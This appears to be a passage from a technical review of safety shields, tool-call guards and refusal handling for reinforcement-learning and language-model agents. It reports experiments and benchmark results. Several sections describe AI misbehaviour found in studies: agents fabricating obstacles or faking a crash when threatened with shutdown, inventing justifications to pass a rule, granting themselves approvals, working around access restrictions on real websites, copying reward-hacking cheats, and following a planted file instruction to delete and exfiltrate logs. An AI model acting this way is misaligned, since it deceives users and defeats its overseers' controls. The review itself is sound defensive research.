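Masking prevents an agent from choosing forbidden actions, but it doesn't teach the agent that they are bad. Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with four equally likely actions, one of which is masked. If the agent takes a permitted action and earns a reward, the update raises that action's score and lowers the scores of the other two permitted actions, but leaves the masked action's score unchanged.

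They tested the consequences by training agents with a mask and then evaluating them without it. Each game lasted at most 200 steps.

| Map size | Return with mask | Return after removing the mask | Choices of an invalid unit per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents kept some of their skill, but on the larger maps most of their choices were invalid. Invalid choices only wasted time in the game, but a physical system might carry out a forbidden action. Masked agents can therefore depend on their shield as much as overridden ones, and possibly more than agents penalized for each override. A ray mask adds another danger, because an agent that had learned the task perfectly by proposing 7.5 to get 3 would produce a force of 7.5 as soon as the mask was gone.

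Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, propose gradually removing a shield that restricts the agent to a set of allowed actions. The agent can become too reliant on the shield for it to be switched off suddenly, but if the shield is phased out during training, the agent can learn to imitate its restrictions. They suggest this for overly cautious shields in settings where a violation would be unfortunate but not critical, because removing the shield also removes the safety guarantee. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) adds that an agent that keeps exploring after training may still violate safety.

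## Enforcing rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

A shield needs a model of everything its environment can do. Developers can build such a model for a water tank, but not easily for customers, warehouses and banks. Agent-C, the solver-based guard that Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, does not need one. It checks whether each proposed call is consistent with the rules and with everything that has happened so far.

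Agent-C can enforce the same rules in two ways. With open-weight models, it returns to an earlier point in the call and lets the model continue differently. With commercial models, it discards the whole call and prompts the model again.

### A language for rules about tool calls

Developers write Agent-C's rules in five forms, which they can combine with "and", "or" and "not". In the table, P and Q are tools.

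| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Every call to P must come after a call to Q | Open a file before reading it |
| After | Every call to P must come before a later call to Q | Close each file after opening it |
| Seq | The run must contain a call to P and, later, a call to Q | Use resource 123, then dispose of it |
| Forall | Every call to P must meet a condition | Never delete the folder `/root` |
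| Exists | At least one call to P must meet a condition | Create resource 456 |

A run with no tool calls satisfies a Before rule but violates a Seq rule. Negating a Seq rule gives a prohibition, such as "never close a file after logging out".

Each form also takes conditions on the calls' arguments. Kamath and colleagues write the rule about closing files as

`After(open(file=f1), True, close(file=f2), f1 == f2)`

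"True" means that the rule applies to every file, and the last condition requires the agent to close the same file it opened. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic: for every time t and file f, if the call at t is open(f), then the call at some later time t′ is close(f).

Conditions can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the shop's records. Tool developers supply small read-only functions for this, such as one that returns an order's owner. Kamath and colleagues note that this isn't possible in AgentSpec, an earlier language for writing rules as triggers, conditions and responses. In one of their tests, a customer identified herself and then asked about an order that belonged to someone else. The agent guarded by AgentSpec tried to look it up, while Agent-C blocked the lookup.

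A rule cannot refer to the result of a call that has not happened yet. An After rule can therefore require a later call, but it cannot require that call to succeed.

### How the solver checks a call

Let τ be the trace including the proposed call, and let Ψ be the rules. Agent-C translates both into logic and passes them to Z3, a widely used solver, which determines whether

τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable,

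meaning that at least one complete, finite run begins with τ and obeys Ψ. Kamath and colleagues rejected the stricter test of whether every continuation obeys the rules, because an agent could nearly always break a rule later, even if it never does.

If the agent proposes to look up Sofia Li's order before she has identified herself, every continuation would contain a lookup with no identification before it. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and Agent-C rejects the call.

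The solver can also find dead ends caused by a combination of rules. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens and must not close files after logging out. Logging out with a file still open breaks neither rule immediately, but the agent could then never satisfy both, so Agent-C blocks the logout.

Agent-C runs a call only if the solver finds the formula satisfiable. In the experiments, the solver had a two-minute limit, and a timeout counted as a rejection, unlike in the mask for C programs.

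### Two ways to find a permitted call

The version for open-weight models builds each call in steps:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text instead of a number, the software deletes only that argument and lets the model try again.
3. When the call is complete, the software reads the relevant records and runs the solver.
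4. If the solver accepts the call, the software executes it. Otherwise it backtracks to the tool's name and makes the rejected choice less likely on the next attempt.

In the version for commercial models, the model writes the whole call, and then the software checks the call's types and runs the solver. If either check fails, the software discards the call and sends the prompt again.

In both algorithms, the solver checks only complete calls. The first algorithm masks tokens to keep the call well formed, but like the second, it enforces the shop's policy by rejecting finished calls. They differ mainly in how much text the software throws away. The first also changes the model's odds when it penalizes rejected choices, unlike the exact sampling methods for stateful agents described earlier.

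After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C inserts a call to a harmless tool, `emit_error`, with a message listing possible reasons for the failure. The message becomes part of the conversation, and the agent continues from there.

If the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, the solver checks whether ending the run there would break a rule. If it would, the run ends with an error and no answer. Otherwise, Agent-C delivers the answer and ends the run normally.

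Kamath and colleagues prove two main theorems about Agent-C. They count a trace as compliant if at least one continuation of it would obey the rules. The soundness theorem shows that adding a tool call returned by Agent-C to a compliant trace keeps it compliant. The second theorem shows that every run that ends normally is compliant. Since no calls can follow the end of a run, such a run has already met all its obligations. The second theorem doesn't cover runs that end with an error.

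### Rules the agent cannot carry out

The solver checks whether a compliant continuation is logically possible, not whether the agent will produce it or the environment will allow it. For example, if a rule requires every opened file to be closed later, the solver can allow the agent to open a file because a later call could close it, but the agent may never make that call, or the call may fail.

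When the agent proposes to open a file, the solver accepts because the agent could close it later. The agent then edits the file and writes its final answer without closing it. The solver finds that the run cannot properly end with the file open, so Agent-C returns an error, but the run is already over and the file stays open.

A run can also end normally with the file open. If the agent calls `close` and the file server returns an error, the call still satisfies the rule, because an After rule cannot require it to succeed.

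In other cases, a tool's result makes it impossible to comply with the rules. Suppose the agent may open each file only once, may close only files it opened successfully, and must call `close` after every call to `open`. The solver accepts the first `open` because it can assume that the call will succeed. If the call fails, the agent can neither close the file nor open it again, so it has no way to comply and Agent-C will reject every later call.

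This case contradicts a step in Kamath and colleagues' longer proof. They argue that recording a result cannot break compliance because rules may refer only to the results of earlier calls, but the failed call becomes an earlier call as soon as the agent proposes its next one. Both theorems above still hold, because the soundness theorem covers the trace before the result arrives and a run in this position can never end normally.

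A shield would avoid such traps by keeping the agent in the winning region, the states from which it can meet its duties whatever the environment does, but that standard is often too strict for tool calls. Almost any server can fail, so the shield would never let the agent open a file, because it couldn't guarantee that the agent could close it. A more practical rule includes an alternative, such as "close the file or alert a person".

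The gap matters less for safety properties, such as rules that forbid a call or require one call before another. All the rules that Kamath and colleagues print for the shop are of this kind. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence of how Agent-C handles duties, which correspond to liveness properties.

### What 100% conformance covers

Agent-C's guarantee applies to the rules as written and to the records the software can read. Three details of the shop's rules show how those rules and records can differ from the policy.

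The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but the rule does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, although the refund tool may.

The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent before a cancellation. Agent-C's rules cover tool calls, not the meaning of the conversation, so the researchers added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which the agent must call to report consent before cancelling an order. But the agent makes this call itself, so it can satisfy the rule even if the customer never consented.

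Finally, the researchers assume that no other process changes the records that Agent-C reads. In a real shop, the warehouse could ship an order just after the software confirms it is still pending.

### Results in simulated customer service

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating the customer. They ran each experiment three times. A run counted as conforming if its trace broke no policies, and as useful if it also completed the task.

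They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, the guard model from the Sofia Li example. The table gives the results for agents based on Qwen3-32B.

| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
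| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The conformance scores of 100% are what the theorems predict for these rules, so they mainly confirm that the software works.

The utility scores are more informative because the theorems don't cover task completion. Agent-C's agent completed about twice as many retail tasks within the policy as the unguarded agent. With DynaGuard, the agent followed the policy more often but completed fewer tasks, partly because DynaGuard rejected many calls.

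On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C, even though utility counts only runs that follow the policy. The difference was one or two of the 50 tasks. With the smaller models, Agent-C had higher utility, by 35.2% to 34.0% with Qwen3-14B and by 39.3% to 26.7% with Qwen3-8B. Agent-C's developers also wrote the AgentSpec rules, and AgentSpec's own developers might have written better ones.

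Commercial models broke fewer rules without a guard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93.0% of retail runs and 70.0% of airline runs. Agent-C raised both figures to 100%. It also raised utility from 76.5% to 80.5% on retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on airline tasks. GPT-5 improved by similar amounts.

The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. In one, Mia Garcia wants a refund sent to her PayPal account, although she paid by credit card. The unguarded Claude agent attempted the refund, even though its instructions included the policy. Across these tasks, it carried out the forbidden request in 29.4% of runs, compared with none under Agent-C.

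With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard.

### Backtracking compared with prompting again

These results cannot show which of Agent-C's two versions works better, because the researchers tested backtracking on the Qwen3 models and re-prompting on Claude and GPT-5. They compared the two directly only once, using Qwen3-8B on the ordinary tasks.

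| Measure | Backtracking | Prompting again |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance, both sets of tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Retail utility | 42.1% | 36.5% |
| Airline utility | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| Retail: tokens written each time the agent ran | 359 | 600 |
| Retail: tokens discarded each time the agent ran | 18 | 257 |

Both versions fully enforced the rules. The backtracking version completed about six more of the 115 retail tasks and about one more of the 50 airline tasks than the other, and it wasted far fewer tokens.

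The comparison may understate how well retrying can work. The Qwen3 models always chose the most likely token, and in the published algorithm the prompt stays the same until the attempts run out, so a second attempt would normally repeat the rejected call. Random sampling, or an explanation after each rejection, might have made retries more successful. Because both versions apply the policy to finished calls, the comparison provides little evidence about masking forbidden tools before the model chooses.

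### Keeping the agent from finishing too early

In October 2026, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, described a shield that also tracks what the agent still has to do. It is for agents that follow procedural manuals. In their main example, a company's travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking, forbids flights shorter than 500 km, and allows business class only under certain conditions. The agent must also complete the booking. The last rule is

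F(booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y)),

where F means "at some point before the end", and x and y are the origin and destination. "Ok" means that the booking succeeded, so a failed attempt does not satisfy the rule. An obligation that the agent has not yet met is an open duty.

Like the shields described earlier, MENTOR turns its rules into a game between the agent and the environment. At each position, it marks the unsafe calls and the calls that would advance an open duty. It blocks `done`, the call that finishes the task, while a duty is open. When it blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one. For example, if the agent tries to book a train too early, MENTOR suggests checking the distance first. A solver separately checks the calls' arguments and can suggest corrected values, such as economy instead of business class.

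In the file example, MENTOR could therefore require the agent to close the file successfully and prevent it from finishing until it does. On the main benchmark, however, agents can make up to 40 calls and MENTOR stops blocking `done` after 25, so a run can still end with an unfulfilled duty.

The game also leaves a gap between rules that can be satisfied and rules that an agent can guarantee to satisfy. Anand and colleagues define a call as safe if the run can still be completed in compliance with the rules afterward. But an airline could reject every booking, so no strategy can guarantee success. Their language can express a duty with an alternative, but only if the manual allows one.

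*SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps an agent from finishing while required steps are missing, but it is much more lenient. It is designed to make agents follow instructions more reliably, not to stop dangerous actions. It counts a step as done when the agent's planned commands match known patterns, before their results are available. If its checker fails, it allows the action, so it would provide little protection for a rule about refunds. Across 15 skills and four combinations of agent and model, it raised the average success rate from 62.6% to 77.7%.

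### Masking and blocking under the same rules

MENTOR can enforce its rules in two ways. The prompt shield blocks a finished call and returns an explanation and a suggestion. The token shield gives the same feedback, but also acts while the model writes the call, masking any token in a tool's name that could lead only to unsafe tools. It also raises the probability of tokens leading to a call that advances an open duty, and raises it further each time the agent chooses something else.

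The token shield still checks every finished call because it masks each argument separately, and the agent could combine two values that are acceptable individually but not together.

Anand and colleagues ran both versions with the same rules on four sets of tasks from MANTRA, a benchmark they had created earlier. They measured the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded and complied in all five runs. The table gives simple averages over the four sets.

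| Agent | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 21% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 56% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 31% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 47% | 60% | 49% |

Masking helped the weakest agent most, because that agent often ignored the written advice. The other three did better on average when they could write a forbidden call and then received an explanation of the problem. On one task, Llama had to check a hospital's food supplies before giving a patient something to eat. It never made the check with the prompt shield and left the patient untreated, but with the token shield it found cheese in the supplies and gave it to the patient.

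This comparison is more direct than Agent-C's, but it still does not isolate the effect of masking. The token shield also promotes useful calls, and it turned off a common setting that excludes very unlikely tokens before sampling. That change alone could have made some agents less reliable.

### Errors in the rules

All of these systems depend on someone translating a policy into rules correctly. Kamath and colleagues wrote Agent-C's rules themselves, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another set from the shop's policy, the list of tools and one worked example. Both sets gave 100% conformance and 42.1% utility with Qwen3-8B on the ordinary retail tasks.

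The identical scores do not show that the two sets are equivalent. In the rule for looking up a customer's profile, the researchers' version requires the profile to belong to the customer who identified herself. Claude's version, as printed, requires only that an email lookup succeeded, so after Sofia Li identified herself, the agent could open James Sanchez's profile. The researchers consider both versions correct. The ordinary tasks evidently did not expose the difference, and the researchers report no results for Claude's rules on the tasks with dishonest customers.

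Anand and colleagues automated the translation with three language-model agents. A translator writes formal rules, an evaluator invents test traces and labels them as compliant or not, and a program finds the traces where the rules and labels conflict. The translator can revise its rules or dispute a label, and the third agent settles the remaining disagreements. The process ends when the rules match the labels or after a fixed number of rounds. A match is only limited evidence that the rules are correct, because the agents all work from the same manual and may misread it in the same way.

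The researchers had different models write the rules and measured how well shielded agents performed, rather than counting errors in the rules directly. On a set of office tasks, Qwen3 8B succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules by Claude Opus 5, 68% with rules by GPT-5.5, and 34% with rules by Claude Sonnet. This measures how much bad rules reduce performance but does not identify which rules are wrong.

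AgentSpec's performance can depend heavily on its rules. On the hospital tasks, Qwen3 8B succeeded in all five runs on 23% of tasks with rules from AgentSpec's own generator, 41% with rules from MENTOR's translation process, and 44% without a shield. The automatically written AgentSpec rules made this agent less reliable. AgentSpec did better with Qwen3.6 on the office tasks, scoring 77% with either set of rules, compared with 70% for MENTOR.

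Benchmarks can also miss errors. In SOP-Bench's patient-intake tasks, an agent must look up a patient's details, such as insurance status, and use the results to register the patient. The simulated registration tool ignores the values it receives and always returns the stored answer, and the scoring program checks only the tools' results. In 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, the agent registered the patient with values that did not match the lookups. MENTOR's prompt shield had a rule against this, and none of the successful runs under it contained such a mismatch.

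Developers may find it easier to write rules for an agent they designed themselves. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, August 2026) presents an agent called Autogrammar, which learns the grammar of a specialized query language from examples. At each step, a language model chooses from a short list of actions, such as proposing a grammar or testing one. The developers restrict these choices with rules in temporal logic. For example, the agent may not test the same grammar twice unless the examples have changed. If the model chooses a forbidden action, the software prompts it to choose again.

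One rule requires the agent to return a grammar as its next action once its time is up. This action is permitted, but the model still has to choose it. An action that starts just before the deadline can also run past it, because the rule applies only to the next choice.

Cheang and colleagues measured errors in the grammars the agent learned, but not in the temporal rules. When the agent had few restrictions, its grammars for an Amazon query language almost never rejected a valid query, but they caught only 55.5% of invalid ones. With extra rules to save time, including a two-hour limit, the grammars caught only 17.6%. The agent ran 3.8 times faster, as the developers intended, but checking that it obeyed every rule would not have revealed that its grammars were much weaker.

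### Tool results in ordinary language

An exact checker compares strings without interpreting them. Agent-C's rules count identification as successful if the lookup returns anything other than "Error: user not found". If a programmer changed the message to "No matching account", a failed identification would pass this test. The rule for looking up orders would still block the call, because it also requires the result to match the owner of the order. The profile rule that Claude wrote lacks this second condition.

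MENTOR uses another language model, the labeler, to interpret the task and any tool results written in ordinary language. If the distance tool returns a sentence, the labeler decides whether the distance is under 500 km, and the exact checker relies on that label. If the labeler is wrong, the shield may allow a forbidden flight or block a permitted one, so the guarantee depends on the labeler's accuracy even though every later step is exact.

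The choice of labeler can matter more than the shield. On the hospital tasks, Qwen3 8B with the prompt shield succeeded in all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 was the labeler, and on 70% with a smaller version of GPT-4.1. With five open-weight models that had no special training for labeling, it succeeded on only 2% to 7%, far below its success rate without a shield. Using a small open-weight model trained on GPT-4.1's labels raised the figure to 68%. On the retail tasks, the success rate was between 35% and 44% with every labeler, possibly because fewer of the rules depended on interpreting text.

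DynaGuard uses the same model to interpret the text and decide whether to allow the call, with no separate labeler. DynaGuard's decisions were inconsistent in MENTOR's tests. When agents requested business class for a short flight without an urgent reason, it blocked the request in 12 runs and allowed it in two.

Autogrammar avoids the problem and keeps its checks exact by applying its rules only to the agent's actions and to variables in its program. But a shop's agent often has to act on information from customers and tools that is written in ordinary language.

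## What agents do after an action is refused

When a guard blocks an action, the agent still has its task. The software can end the run, ask for another action, or ask for another and explain what was wrong. All three responses enforce the same rule, but the agent may behave very differently after each. Logs of unguarded runs can't be used to predict this behavior. In Ray's example, two agents behaved differently only after an action was blocked.

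### Halting or asking again

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) tested a shield on agents in a simulated file system. The agent had to get a confirmation before making an authorized change to a production system. It could read, change permissions, write, delete, send or halt, and each read had a 50% chance of producing the confirmation. A run was unsafe if the agent gave itself access to production before the confirmation and then wrote or deleted something there. It was also unsafe if the agent deleted something elsewhere and then sent a message.

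The researchers computed the shield from 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent that never did either of these things. The shield uses the worst probabilities that fit the logs, and forbids enough actions to keep the risk of harm in a run of 10 calls at or below 5%. This guarantee holds with 95% confidence for any agent behind the shield, so a developer can replace the model without computing a new shield. The guarantee assumes that developers have listed every possible result of each call, and that the facts the shield tracks are enough to predict those results.

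Baheri and Wei compared five shields built from the same logs. A competent agent succeeded 99% of the time with each shield, but an adversary that sought harm did better against some shields than others.

| Shield | Adversary's chance of causing harm | Share of state–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the logged frequencies as exact | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 100% | 0% |
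| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 8.3% |
| Assumes the worst case that fits the logs | 0% | 4.2% |

The top two shields failed because the dangerous actions never appeared in the logs. An agent that looks for another route after a refusal may try actions like these.

The researchers then put Qwen2.5 language models behind the worst-case shield. When a model proposed a forbidden call, the software blocked the call and prompted the model again, halting the run on the fourth refusal in a row. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete production logs and send them out. The table gives results for models that always chose the most likely reply.

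| Model size | Unsafe runs without shield | Unsafe runs with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Blocked proposals per 100 executed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |

The 3B model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call and the software prompted it again, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Baheri and Wei did not run the language models with immediate halting, but a run that ends at the first forbidden call cannot recover this way.

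The 1.5B model always began with the forbidden permission change, never succeeded, and always halted safely. Asking it again did not help because it lacked the ability to succeed. The 7B model proposed forbidden calls only when it followed the hidden instruction. These calls were deletions, and the shield blocked all 39 without reducing the model's success.

Asking the agent for another proposal did not weaken the guarantee here, because a blocked proposal changes nothing in the file system and the shield applies the same exact test to the fourth proposal as to the first. With a fallible checker, each new attempt is another chance to let through an action that should be blocked.

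### Explaining the refusal

An agent whose action is refused without explanation often repeats it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks each, with an exact checker on every tool call. In one version, the agent learned only that the refused call had not run, while in the other it also received the violated rule's name and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

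| Measure, all five models | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The increase in recoveries was statistically significant, but the increase in completed tasks was not (p = 0.13). Without a guard, the agents completed 72.7% of tasks. Four of the five models did better when refusals came with reasons. The largest, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 75.9% to 71.2%, but chance probably explains much of this drop, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare refusals, it was never refused when run with reasons.

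Agents still rarely recovered from a refusal when they were given a reason for it. That isn't necessarily bad, since some refused actions should never happen. For others, the software might find the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, and their program found a provably permitted alternative for 88. The agents never received these corrections, so the effect on their behavior is unknown.

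Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, measured the overhead of replanning. In 400 simulated medical evacuations, a scripted planner had to deliver a casualty's record and always tried the fastest facility first. It had no information about the record-sharing rules. After a refusal, it used the stated reason to choose another facility or request the missing authority.

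The shield reduced the share of runs in which the planner broke a rule from 77.0% to zero, but it also reduced the share of records delivered from 100% to 85.0%. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. The planner recovered in 80.5% of the 308 runs with a refusal and gave up in the other 60 because it could not reach a permitted facility. Since the researchers had programmed the planner to respond correctly, this recovery rate reflects the scenarios more than the abilities of real agents.

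The experiment also included 12 runs per condition with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B. The model never reached a forbidden state with the shield in place. But the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per run even when nobody was attacking the agent, so a real model may need to replan much more than the scripted one.

### Inventing an obstacle

When an agent has no permitted way to do what the user wants, it should say so, but its other instructions may rule that out. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studied a banking agent based on GPT-4o, now an old model. The agent had to help customers, stay in character and keep its rules secret, while the software blocked the action each customer asked for. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer.

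The researchers increased the pressure on the agent in stages and removed its alternatives to fabrication one at a time. They recorded no fabrication in 420 turns at the five mildest levels, although at the fifth the agent cited audit restrictions that were not in its prompt. Some of what it did instead was also undesirable. In the first 360 turns, it revealed data from its prompt 62 times and dropped its assigned character 26 times.

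After the data was removed and the agent was told not to break character, it began to invent technical problems, such as a delayed transfer to a nonexistent billing module. The agent fabricated obstacles in six of eight subsequent 60-turn sessions. It did so in 14 of 240 turns at the lower of two pressure levels and 71 of 240 at the higher one.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary customer service. The instructions seem to have accumulated from level to level, so by this stage the agent had permission to give plausible explanations and had already been given hints to use this kind of strategy. At the higher level, the prompt also contained fragments of error messages, which the agent completed. However, the hints alone had no such effect while the agent still had other options, which suggests that removing those options mattered.

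The fabrications were also hard to reverse. In six single trials, the researchers gave the agent the correct billing data partway through. The agent used the data when it had not yet fabricated anything, used it only partly after one fabricated reply, and ignored it in all four trials where it had already fabricated more than one reply.

The study began with a more extreme case, an uncontrolled test in which a user threatened to terminate the agent. The agent produced what looked like software error messages until the user relented. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, no such errors had occurred. They saw this feigned crash only once, and not in their controlled experiments.

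An agent can also invent facts to satisfy a rule. Anand and colleagues found that agents in their travel-booking tests often made up an urgent reason before trying to book business class. A checker that accepted the agent's own account as evidence would let such a booking through.

### Reaching the same effect another way

An agent still has the same goal after an action is refused. Suppose a rule forbids a shop's agent to call the refund tool after 30 days. If the agent is still trying to satisfy the customer, it might issue store credit of the same value. The guarantee applies only to the actions the rule covers, so an agent that plans again may choose a different action that has the same effect.

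Looking for another route after a refusal can lead to good or bad results. When Baheri and Wei's 3B model did this, it got the confirmation it should have had. Its shield tracked the harmful states themselves and covered all of the agent's few tools, so the remaining routes were unlikely to lead to harm.

Kekatos and colleagues found that three tools in their system could put a patient's record in a forbidden place without passing through the check, although the rule on where records could go was correct. They discovered one of these gaps when an agent accidentally used it during a live run. The agent could also grant itself an approval that another rule required, much as Agent-C's agent could report consent that a customer had never given.

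An agent can cause some harms through the text of its reply, without using a tool. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks that did harm this way succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with a guard and 41.0% without one.

Similar behavior has occurred on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of cases, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data behind an access or payment restriction, or got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In most of the cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

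Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported in July and September. The report is a collection of examples, so it can't show how often Claude stops when it meets a restriction. As Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, which removed a whole class of routes.

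### Rejected work that other agents can see

When several agents work together, they may get ideas from one another's rejected work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

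When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did when a shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Rejection therefore lowered the rate but left it far above that of agents working alone. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, which would explain why the label matters so much, and that a visible cheat shows teammates a working method, whatever its label. Hiding rejected cheats from teammates would address the second problem, but Vaid has not tested it.

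Cheating could continue after the original task. On a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

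Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. In a separate test with unlabeled cheats, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings.

### Whether masking avoids the conflict

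A mask prevents the agent from writing a forbidden call, so the agent never sees a refusal. It can't repeat the call or learn the exact boundary of a rule by testing which calls fail. But it still has the same goal and its other tools, so it can choose a substitute. If the mask also prevents the agent from honestly declining to answer, the agent may have to invent something. For example, it may make up a required order number that the customer never gave.

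None of these experiments tested whether agents fabricated or found substitutes more often under a mask or after a visible refusal. The closest comparison, Anand and colleagues' test of their prompt and token shields, measured only compliance and completed tasks.

As with the ban on "refund", masking hides the conflict from reviewers unless the software logs how much probability the mask removes. In Baheri and Wei's test, the 39 blocked deletions identified every run in which the 7B model had followed the hidden instruction. If a mask had removed the delete command, an ordinary log would have shown only what the model did instead.

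### Rules about effects

A rule can forbid an effect instead of a particular command. Kekatos and colleagues' shield tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and refuses it if the result would break a rule. In its strictest setting, it stopped all nine test attacks and refused none of nine legitimate runs. A guard that judged each call without any history missed six of the attacks and refused three of the legitimate runs. But the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, so other attacks might succeed more often.

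This approach works only if the software has an accurate account of what every tool can do. After finding gaps in their system, Kekatos and colleagues added a test that takes each tool capable of placing a record and tries to place one somewhere forbidden. The test passes only if every attempt is refused. They also changed the system to ignore approvals that the agent issued to itself.

Sankar and colleagues tested agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions. They described the effects of 199 tools and required explicit permission for each effect. Attacks made directly in the request succeeded in 5.9% of runs, down from 57.9%. But success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had granted no permission to change anything. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, success stayed at about 75%.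 Broader permissions would probably allow more useful work and also more attacks. The software also refused tools whose effects it could not predict, such as general shell commands, which many coding agents need.

### Refusal limits and human review

Limits on repeated refusals stop an agent from wasting time or searching indefinitely for a gap in the rules. Agent-C has such a limit. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for computer-using agents that explains each refusal and allows a fixed number of revisions. Baheri and Wei's limit of four ended the runs in which the 1.5B model kept making the same mistake. They did not try other limits, so their results don't show whether four was too many or too few.

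Any permitted call resets the count of consecutive refusals, so an agent could alternate between harmless and forbidden calls without ever reaching a limit on that count. A limit on total refusals in a run would catch this, but it would also end more long runs in which the agent was making honest mistakes.

If the agent's last allowed attempt is refused, the software can alert a person. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permanently blocks the tool call and sends a person the full history, including the reasons for each refusal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter response for models that try to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. A classifier blocks the action, ends the task without allowing another attempt, and alerts a person.

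The experiments in this section do not show how well people handle such alerts. Baheri and Wei assume in their guarantee that handing over to a person is safe. Kekatos and colleagues did not simulate the operator's decision either. When their default setting referred one of the nine attacks to an operator instead of refusing it, they counted the attack as successful.

### Training agents to stop

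An agent that stops when it has no permitted way forward would need fewer of these safeguards, but it must first have the option to stop. The guard prompt in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets an agent decline the task or revise its call, and rechecks any revision. Rodríguez and colleagues' compliance agent did not fabricate at the lower pressure level, apparently because its formal role let it say that it was not authorized to comment.

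Letting agents stop and report a problem does not always keep them from cheating. All of Vaid's agents could stop and report the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, but most agents based on several other models cheated. Differences in training may explain part of this, but Vaid did not vary the training and tested only one Anthropic model. Claude models also do not always stop at a restriction, as the cases on real websites show.

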